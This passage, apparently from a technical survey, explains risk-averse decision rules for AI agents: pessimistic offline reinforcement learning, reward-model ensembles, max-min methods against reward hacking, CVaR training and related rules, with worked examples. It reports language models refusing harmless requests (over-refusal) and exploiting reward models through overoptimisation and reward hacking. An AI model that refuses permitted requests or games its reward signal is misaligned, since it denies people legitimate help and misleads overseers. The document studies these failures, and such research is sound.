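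Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably stay in situations the data cover, and that it will do well if every way of staying there over the long term is good. The same reasoning suggests that removing harmful steps from the data could make agents safer. They tested this by deleting every such step from a set of safety benchmarks and training two ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, although they still caused too much harm in one group of tasks.

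The effect was much weaker when the data contained both good and bad ways to survive. In the half-cheetah simulation, for example, where falling can't end a run and every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data. The true reward also mattered more when datasets mixed many policies. Conservative Q-learning was less robust to wrong rewards than two provably pessimistic methods.

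For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism that scored best on the true reward. A designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't do this. The choice wasn't always reliable either. For one method on one hopping dataset, the chosen setting averaged 101 in two tuning runs but only 59 in ten new ones.

These results show that pessimism doesn't always lead to inaction. The maximin agent in the three-action table chooses Wait, but a pessimistic offline agent falls back on the behavior in its data. If the data came from a robot that mostly stood still, the agent would probably stand still too. Li and colleagues warn that unwanted patterns in the data, such as social biases, may persist even if someone corrects the rewards.

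### Several judges instead of one

Developers often train language models on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training for too long leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates.

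Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}(R_i-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean. A made-up example with $\lambda=0.5$ shows how they differ.

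| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Excellent | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The mean ranks the flattering answer above the plain one because a single reward model greatly overrates it. The minimum and the penalised mean both correct this. The penalised mean also ranks the excellent answer first, but the minimum ranks that answer below the plain one because it counts only the one low score and ignores the four high ones.

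Coste and colleagues used the scores of a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as the true scores, in place of human judgements. In some tests, they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. In one test, a small language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the reward models picked the best. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the true score by up to about 30 percent with clean data and 75 percent with noisy data. The researchers found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean score, but they did find it with the plain mean when the data were noisy.

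The second test used reinforcement learning, where developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which made the answers considerably worse. With the minimum or the penalised mean, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. The minimum always did at least as well as the average single reward model in this test, although Coste and colleagues had warned that it might sacrifice performance. Pessimism about the reward harmed performance less here than a general restriction on changing the language model's behaviour.

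An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained all five on the same data, so they could all overrate the same output, and then even the lowest score would be too high. Ensembles also take more memory and computation than a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to measure the uncertainty of an already trained reward model that takes less memory and computation.

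### The worst reward that still fits

A designer can also guard against rewards that no model in an ensemble has learned. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents that train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well on the proxy but worse on the true reward than a trusted reference policy. The paper assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ in the situations the reference policy visits. An adversary then picks the reward that fits this assumption and is worst for the agent.

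The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, which turns the agent's objective into

$$r\,g(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)-g(\pi)^2}.$$

Here $g(\pi)$ is how far the policy's average proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2(\pi)$ measures how much the situations it visits and the actions it takes there differ from the reference policy's. The reference policy scores 0. Suppose a new policy has $g=2$ and $\chi^2=5$. With $r=0.6$ it scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent prefers it to the reference policy. With $r=0.3$ it scores about −0.35, so the agent keeps the reference policy. The reference policy therefore has the same role as Wait, and a lower $r$ makes the agent less willing to depart from it.

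Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but doesn't solve for the worst reward. The table gives true rewards in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. The third row uses the $r$ they selected for each task based on worst-case performance.

| | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
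|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 6.0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 9.1 |
| Max-min, selected *r* | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 8.2 |
| Max-min, *r* = 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.1 |
| Max-min, *r* = 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 | 8.2 |
| Max-min, *r* = 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.2 |
| Max-min, *r* = 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.4 |

With the selected values of $r$, the max-min method beat the reference policy in every task. It did worse than ORPO on traffic and tomatoes, and better on the other two tasks. In a fifth test, on a language model, the true reward was 16.0 for the reference policy, 16.1 for a reward-model ensemble, 16.3 for max-min and 16.5 for ORPO. ORPO had an advantage because Liu and colleagues chose its settings using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see. The max-min method helped most in the worst case. On traffic,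 it scored −268 under the worst reward that fitted the assumption, while ORPO scored about −19,600.

The max-min method lost useful performance when $r$ was too low. With $r=0.1$, it did worse than the reference policy in all four tasks, and in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did worse at every tested value up to 0.6. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that anticipates extreme forms of reward hacking. But excessive caution can't fully explain the results, because the reference policy guarantees a score of 0, and an agent that solved the problem exactly would do at least as well if the true correlation was at least $r$. Training must also have failed to find good policies, perhaps because the method has to estimate how often the agent visits each situation.

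A high $r$, which makes the agent trust the proxy more, could be just as harmful. In the traffic and tomato tasks, true reward again fell below the reference policy's at $r=0.7$ and $r=0.9$. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.4 worked well in only two of the four tasks. If people can label some situations with the true reward, the designer can estimate $r$ instead.

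In a second version of the method, the designer limits the adversary to changing the weights on a known list of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. This restriction raised the true reward from −750 to −675 on traffic and from −11.0 to −9.9 on pandemic policy. This version lost part of its worst-case advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

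### Refusing harmless requests

Language models trained to avoid harm sometimes refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain which household cleaners are dangerous to mix because someone could use the answer to make a toxic gas, although most people who ask want to avoid doing so. Testers can measure over-refusal by counting how often a model rejects harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They also need to check how it handles harmful requests, since a model that answered everything would have no over-refusal. Over-refusal resembles choosing Wait in the three-action table, because the model gives up a likely benefit to avoid an unlikely harm. But the model doesn't list the possible worlds and compare each action's worst payoff, as a formal maximin rule requires. Its training has made it more likely to refuse requests with certain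 features, so it may refuse one wording of a question and answer another. A maximin agent would treat both wordings the same way if the worst possible use of the answer was the same.

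## Rules between the worst case and the average

In the three-action table, maximin picks Wait and the expected-value rule picks Bold. Several rules lie between the two, and each has a setting that controls how cautious the agent is. Most of them pick Careful over a wide range of settings, but they fail in different ways.

### Mixing the best and worst payoffs

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs:

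$$h\min_w u(a,w)+(1-h)\max_w u(a,w)$$

The weight $h$ runs from 0 to 1, and $h=1$ gives maximin. Wait scores 0, Careful scores $6-7h$ and Bold scores $10-210h$. The agent therefore picks Bold if $h$ is below about 2 percent, Careful if $h$ is between about 2 percent and 6/7 (about 86 percent), and Wait if $h$ is higher.

The rule ignores every payoff between the two extremes. This makes some sense for an agent that knows nothing about which world is true. Its choice shouldn't change if one world is split into several identical copies, so it can't weight worlds by counting them. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that Hurwicz characterised the rules that depend only on the best and worst payoffs, and that Kenneth Arrow helped him improve the result. Their joint paper, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (published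 online in 2011), begins by trying to define complete ignorance.

When an agent has data, Hurwicz's rule uses it strangely. In the earlier ten-patient trial, for any $h$ above 0 and below 99.99 percent, the rule adopts the new treatment only if all ten patients recover. In the best case, the treatment always works, so all ten would recover. Adopting it after nine recoveries as well would add nothing to the best case and would slightly lower the worst. If the new treatment cures 90 percent of patients, the planner rejects it about two times in three.

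A smaller change keeps maximin and adds a rule for breaking ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) looks for a policy that has the best worst case and that no other policy dominates. This helps when many policies tie, as they do if a slot machine might never pay. In the three-action table, however, Wait is the only maximin choice, so the agent would still pick it.

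### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_\beta\,d\beta,$$

where $q_\beta$ is the payoff at the $\beta$-quantile, so that a share $\beta$ of outcomes is no better. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, Bold's worst outcomes are world 3 (1 percent) and world 2 (9 percent), which average (0.01 × −200 + 0.09 × 2)/0.10 = −18.2. Careful scores 3.5 and Wait scores 0, so the agent picks Careful. It does so for any $\alpha$ between 1.25 and about 64 percent, and picks Wait below that range and Bold above it.

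CVaR is also a worst case over a limited set of distributions, as Grand-Clément explains. The set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the worst of these for Bold raises world 3 from 1 to 10 percent and world 2 from 9 to 90 percent, which again gives −18.2. The rule is therefore a form of maximin expected utility in which $\alpha$ alone sets the width of the set. At 10 percent, it covers probabilities that are up to ten times too low, but not a world to which the designer gave zero probability.

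### Plans that change halfway

An agent that recalculates CVaR after each step can abandon its own plan. Suppose a robot has a 90 percent chance of an easy route, worth 20 points, and a 10 percent chance of a hard route, where it faces the three-action table. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the worst outcomes are exactly those on the hard route, so the robot plans to choose Bold, which has the highest average there. If it reaches the hard route and applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes, it chooses Careful.

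The robot can keep to its plan by remembering the cut-off that originally separated the worst 10 percent of outcomes from the rest. But the best action may then depend on the rewards it has already received as well as the current situation, which makes planning harder.

Designers can instead apply CVaR separately at every step, which makes planning easy but can bring back excessive caution. In the 15-point trip over two patches of road, where ice subtracts 10 points and a clear patch subtracts 1, suppose now that each patch has an independent 10 percent chance of ice. Over the whole trip, the worst 10 percent of outcomes average 3.1 points, so the agent goes. Applying CVaR at each patch amounts to assuming that both are icy, as a rectangular planner does, so the agent stays home. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes whole-trip CVaR as giving nature one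 budget for the entire run, not a new one at each step.

Grand-Clément cites a result that limits the possible compromises between the average and the worst case. Under fairly general assumptions, these two are the only scores that depend solely on the distribution of total returns, that the agent can compute one step at a time, and that meet the usual conditions for a "coherent" measure of risk, such as doubling when every payoff doubles.

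### Training that discards its successes

The standard way to train an agent for CVaR is to run a batch of attempts, keep the worst share $\alpha$ and adjust the policy to improve those. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can prevent the agent from learning. Their agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path passes a spot where a guard is present in 20 percent of attempts and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The short path has the better average score, but a longer path that avoids the guard has better scores in the worst 5 percent of attempts.

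The standard method learned from the worst 20 attempts in each batch of 400. Sometimes up to half of the attempts in a batch took the long path, but those attempts were never among the worst 20. In most batches, all 20 reached neither the guard nor the goal and had the same return of −32, so comparing them didn't show which changes would help.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". If a share $\beta$ of attempts tie for the lowest return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, they prove that the chance of escaping within $n$ training steps is at most

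$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2},$$

where $N$ is the batch size. With $\beta$ at 25 percent, $\alpha$ at 5 percent and batches of 400, that is less than one in ten million, even after a million steps.

One method starts by learning from every attempt and gradually narrows to the worst 5 percent, while making guards that impose high penalties more common in training. Neither part worked alone. With gradual narrowing, the agent took the short path, and with extra guards, it failed to notice the long one. With both, it took the long path. The method requires the designer to be able to control the training conditions. In another test, agents rented servers to handle requests. The agent trained for the average kept four servers by default and coped less well with sudden peaks. The agent trained with the standard CVaR method kept eight at all times, while the one trained with the new method kept five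 and added more when needed.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every attempt but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that this gives the CVaR policy if the cap is the $\alpha$-quantile of that policy's returns. In the three-action table with $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the right cap is 4, which gives averages of 3.95 for Careful, 1.78 for Bold and 0 for Wait. If the cap were 0, Wait would be the best action, because no success would score above 0. Mead, Costen and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the cap slightly above what a do-nothing policy would score.

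The designer usually has to estimate the cap during training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal that uses all the attempts to improve the quantiles in the tail. Since CVaR is the average of those quantiles, the objective stays the same. In a maze with a risky shortcut, the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high rewards but, even with the correct cap, didn't avoid the shortcut in every training run. The new method quickly settled on the safe path. Luo and Delage haven't proved that their method converges from every starting point.

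### Quantiles and rare disasters

A quantile rule scores each action by one point in its distribution of outcomes instead of averaging everything below that point. At the 5 percent quantile, Careful scores 4, Bold 2 and Wait 0, so the agent picks Careful. It would still pick Careful if Bold lost a million points in world 3, because that world's probability is below 5 percent. If Bold scored 5 instead of 2 in world 2, the agent would pick Bold however much it lost in world 3. At quantiles above 10 percent, the agent picks Bold even with the original scores.

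Manski and Tetenov point out one advantage of ignoring the size of losses. The ranking of options stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the payoffs, so the designer has to order the outcomes from worst to best but needn't decide how much worse one is than another.

They also combine quantiles with maximin. For each rule, the planner takes a low quantile of the results it could produce in each world with different trial data, then picks the rule whose lowest quantile across worlds is highest. Ordinary maximin rejected the rule of adopting the new treatment after nine or more successes in ten because of a tiny possible loss. But if the new treatment is worse, the trial has at most about a 1 percent chance of leading to its adoption, so the 5 percent quantile stays at 50 percent, the same as for never adopting it.

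The two rules now tie, so the planner may use the data but doesn't have to. Rejecting dominated rules would break the tie in favour of using the data, because the trial-based rule has the higher quantile if the new treatment cures more than about 96 percent of patients.

Quantiles can also make a bad rule look perfect. Manski and Tetenov show that if regret counts only when the chance of a wrong choice is at least $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is above one half, a planner who ignores the data and tosses a coin has zero regret in every world. With $\lambda$ below one half, zero regret requires data precise enough to distinguish worlds where one treatment is better from worlds where the other is better. No amount of data is enough if worlds of the two kinds can be arbitrarily similar.

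### Gradual aversion to bad models

Maximin expected utility judges an action by its worst average over a set of models. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the models but give the bad ones extra influence:

$$\sum_m \mu(m)\,\phi\!\left(\sum_w p_m(w)\,u(a,w)\right)$$

Here $\mu(m)$ is the agent's probability for model $m$, and $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ flattens as payoffs rise, a low average payoff under one model hurts more than an average that is high by the same amount under another model helps. Klibanoff and colleagues stress that this separates the agent's uncertainty about the models, $\mu$, from how much it dislikes that uncertainty, $\phi$.

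Suppose the agent gives an 80 percent chance to a model in which world 3 never happens and a 20 percent chance to one in which world 3 has a probability of 5 percent. World 2 has a probability of 9 percent in both. Bold averages 9.28 under the first model and −1.22 under the second, while Careful averages 5.82 and 5.47. With $\phi(x)=-e^{-\kappa x}$, the agent picks Bold if $\kappa$ is below about 0.13 and Careful if it is higher. It never picks Wait, because Careful has a good average under both models. As $\kappa$ grows, the rule approaches maximin expected utility, a limit that *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) also describes.

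Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms about choices between actions. But the rule requires a probability for each model, which the designer may not have, and it can still lead to changes of plan. Suppose the robot sees a flag before predicting whether the road is clear, and earns 1 point if it is right. It thinks it equally likely that red always means "clear" or always means "blocked", with green meaning the opposite. Its best plan before seeing the flag is still to predict "clear" whatever the color. But if it reconsiders after seeing red, and $\kappa$ is above about 0.69, it sometimes predicts "blocked". *Dynamic Programming* (2024) sets out a version that applies the function at every step, which makes step-by-step planning possible.

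"Soft-robust" rules let nature choose any distribution but charge it for moving away from the designer's estimate. (Some authors use the same name for other methods.) If the charge is a standard measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, the score has a simple form:

$$\min_{p'}\left[\sum_w p'(w)u(a,w)+\frac1\kappa D(p',p)\right]=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_w p(w)\,e^{-\kappa u(a,w)}$$

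With $\kappa=0.01$, Careful scores 5.75, Bold 2.38 and Wait 0. The right-hand side ranks actions in the same order as expected value would with utilities that penalise losses exponentially, so this is one way to build caution into the utilities, as Soares recommended. Large but unlikely losses can still stop the agent from acting. An action that earns 6 points but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 3,000 scores about −928.

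### A limit on catastrophe

A designer who mainly fears disasters can maximise the average subject to a limit on their probability:

$$\max_a \sum_w p(w)u(a,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{catastrophe}\mid a)\le\delta$$

If losing more than 100 points counts as a catastrophe, as in the guardrail example, the agent picks Careful when $\delta$ is below 1 percent and Bold otherwise. But a tiny change in the estimate for world 3 can change the choice, and the rule treats a loss of 101 points the same as a loss of a million. The limit also has to cover the agent's whole deployment, because many small risks add up.

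### Compromises tested against the extremes

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a compromise with average-case and worst-case methods. The compromise agent assigns probabilities to different models and scores policies by either the mean or the CVaR over them. The other methods include Q-learning, which learns from average results, and a distributionally robust method, which plans for the worst model in a set. In a coin-tossing problem, the tests changed the chance of heads to as little as 0.3 or as much as 0.9 and recorded each agent's worst result. The compromise beat Q-learning in most of 20 training stages, even when it used the mean. In a second problem, it also beat the robust method at the level of change tested, and using CVaR increased its advantage. This is a strong result for the compromise because the robust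 method is designed to do well in the worst case.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) presents a method that predicts which tasks an agent will do badly on and trains it more on those. In three sets of simulated robot tasks, the method had the best results on the hardest tasks and a competitive average. Another method that focused on hard tasks noticeably reduced average performance with a walking robot.

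### Choosing the setting

A designer who has data can choose $\alpha$ based on how far the estimates could be wrong. Suppose world 3 has occurred in 1 percent of trials. The table uses the highest rate that the data leave plausible (a 95 percent upper limit) and the value of $\alpha$ that lets nature raise the estimate to that rate but no further.

| World 3 in the data | Highest plausible rate | α | Choice |
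|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 4.7% | 21% | Careful |
| 10 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 59% | Careful |
| 100 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 85% | Bold |

Unlike a maximin agent, this one becomes bolder as the evidence improves. The method fails for a disaster that has never happened, because an estimate of zero stays zero when multiplied. The designer then has to judge how improbable a disaster must be before the agent may ignore it, as with Cohen and Hutter's β.

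When caution mainly causes delay, the designer can weigh the delay against the harm it prevents. *DiffCVaR* (2026) trains a robot to move among obstacles under a safety limit based on CVaR. In a test with more obstacles than in training, the robot collided in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 57.6 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its average travel time was 16.25 units instead of 5.85. That is about 21 extra units of time for each collision avoided. The delay is worth accepting if a collision would injure someone, but perhaps not if it would only scratch a warehouse robot.

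The agent's objective must also penalize delay. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) reward an agent at the end of its task according to how well others can do afterwards, either on average or in the worst case. They note that an agent expecting a penalty at the end may avoid finishing. They prove that the best policy finishes if every step is penalized, future rewards count in full and finishing is always possible.

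Some settings depend on the designer's judgement alone, because no experiment can show that 30 percent is the right weight for Hurwicz's rule or that catastrophe begins at a loss of 100 points. But a designer can calculate which values would change the agent's choice before arguing about the exact number. In the three-action table, the agent would take Careful whether one person set $\alpha$ at 5 percent or another set it at 50 percent. If one of them wanted 70 percent, the agent would take Bold, and they would have a good reason to collect more data on world 3 before deciding.
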